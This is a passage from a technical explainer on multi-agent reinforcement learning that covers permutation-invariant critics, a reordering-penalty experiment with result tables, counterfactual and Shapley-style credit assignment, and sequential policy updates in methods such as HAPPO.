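| One shared policy, acting in a random order | The actions already chosen | Yes |

Agents can act in turn and still use an invariant critic, because the proof requires only that the joint policy be symmetric. In the XOR game, if the first agent chooses its action by a coin toss and the second takes the opposite action, (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 1/2. Relabelling the agents leaves the probabilities unchanged if the program draws a new random order at every step, as Fu and colleagues do in training, and the network receives no identity tags.

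The error from leaving out the tags can also shrink as separate policies improve, because the best achievable value is invariant. In Bridge, for example, an agent that always waits delays the team when it is the closer one. If both agents learned to let the closer one cross first, swapping them would no longer change the value.

### When a penalty makes agents act alike

Designers who keep identity or position codes in a policy may want to make it depend less on the order in which agents are listed. Thakur and Singhal used a training penalty to do this in cooperative navigation. They shuffle the agents, run the transformer policy and put the outputs back in the original order. The penalty is the squared difference between these outputs and the outputs for the unshuffled agents.

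The table shows averages over three training runs with three agents. The version with a weight of 0.01 also trained on shuffled data.

| Penalty weight | Return | Share of actions that change under reordering | Share of steps on which all agents act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −34.7 ± 4.5 | 0.498 | 0.187 |
| 0.01 | −41.8 ± 6.2 | 0.196 | 0.739 |
| 0.05 | −34.1 ± 17.1 | 0.112 | 0.878 |

The penalty made the policy less sensitive to agent order, but the agents also acted alike far more often. Thakur and Singhal explain that the penalty is zero when the policy gives every agent the same output, because shuffling the agents then changes nothing. They also tried rewarding differences between the agents' action probabilities, but with a penalty weight of 0.05, this lowered the share of steps on which the agents acted identically only from 0.878 to 0.826.

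The symmetry itself doesn't require the agents to act alike here, because they observe different things. A transformer without identity or position codes has zero penalty whatever its weights are, so the penalty would not push its outputs to be equal. Thakur and Singhal suggest such architectures as a possible solution but didn't test them.

The penalty applies to the policy, so the experiment is also not evidence against invariant critics. A critic could satisfy a similar penalty by giving every situation the same value, but its ordinary loss would then be large because returns differ between situations.

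Results with four agents come from a single training run per setting:

| Penalty weight | Return | Share of steps on which all agents act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −58.43 | 0.582 |
| 0.00025 | −64.99 | 0.293 |
| 0.0005 | −43.12 | 0.811 |
| 0.001 | −66.65 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | −28.04 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | −82.00 | 1.000 |

According to the paper's text, a weight of 0.0005 gave the best return, but the best score in the table is −28.04, for a weight of 0.01. With that weight, all four agents chose the same single action at every step. The agents with a weight of 0.05 did this too and had the worst return. One of these two teams may have stood still while the other kept moving in one direction. Since no policy with varied actions did better than the best constant policy, these runs are weak evidence about teams that have learned the task.

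### Does one team value hide who contributed?

A single value for the team doesn't show which agents contributed to it. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem in teams that learn from one shared reward, where one agent does little while another does the work. A critic for V doesn't solve this by itself, because every agent's update uses the same team advantage in the MAPPO objective that Kuba and colleagues write out. The same is true with an MLP critic, so permutation invariance isn't the cause.

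A critic for Q takes every agent's action as input, so a program can separate the agents' contributions by changing one agent's action, keeping the others fixed and comparing the two values. Suppose Q is the number of landmarks the team covers, and agent A goes to the left landmark while B and C both go to the right one.

| Change | Team value | Contribution of the agent that changed |
|---|---|---|
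| None | 2 | – |
| A waits | 1 | 1 |
| B waits | 2 | 0 |
| C waits | 2 | 0 |

If Q is permutation-invariant, each agent keeps the same contribution when the list of agents is reordered. COMA and MAAC estimate an agent's contribution by comparing the Q-value of its chosen action with a counterfactual baseline, which is the average Q-value over the actions its policy might have chosen.

These contributions need not add up to the team's result. B and C each get 0, although the team would lose a landmark if both waited. In the XOR game, when both agents choose by coin toss, a successful pair has Q = 1 and V = 0.5, so the team's advantage is 0.5. With the counterfactual baseline, each agent also gets an advantage of 0.5, so the two sum to 1.

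Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's advantage splits exactly if the agents receive credit in turn. An agent's share is the change in expected value when it commits to its action, after the earlier agents have committed to theirs and while the rest still follow their policies. In the XOR game, the first agent's choice leaves the expected value at 0.5, so its share is 0. The second agent's choice raises the value to 1, so its share is 0.5. Reversing the order swaps the shares, even though Q is invariant. Averaging over both orders gives each agent 0.25, which is its Shapley value.

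Even when each agent follows its exact gradient, updating all agents at once can lower the reward. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, the reward is a₁a₂ and the agents' average actions are −0.25 and 0.25. Agent 1 can improve the reward by raising its action and agent 2 by lowering its own. If both move by 1 at once, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, agent 2 can instead improve the reward by raising its action. Its average becomes 1.25, and the expected reward rises to 0.94.

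Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents one at a time, and each update accounts for the earlier ones. In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and colleagues list three such methods, HATRPO, HAPPO and HASAC, and note that they work even when agents have different roles and observations.

Counterfactual comparisons also need an accurate critic, because they depend on small differences between large values. If the team value is about 100 and one agent contributes 1, an error of 1% in either estimate is as large as the contribution. Mean pooling makes these differences harder to learn in large teams, because with n agents, a change in one agent's encoding moves the average by only 1/n of that change.
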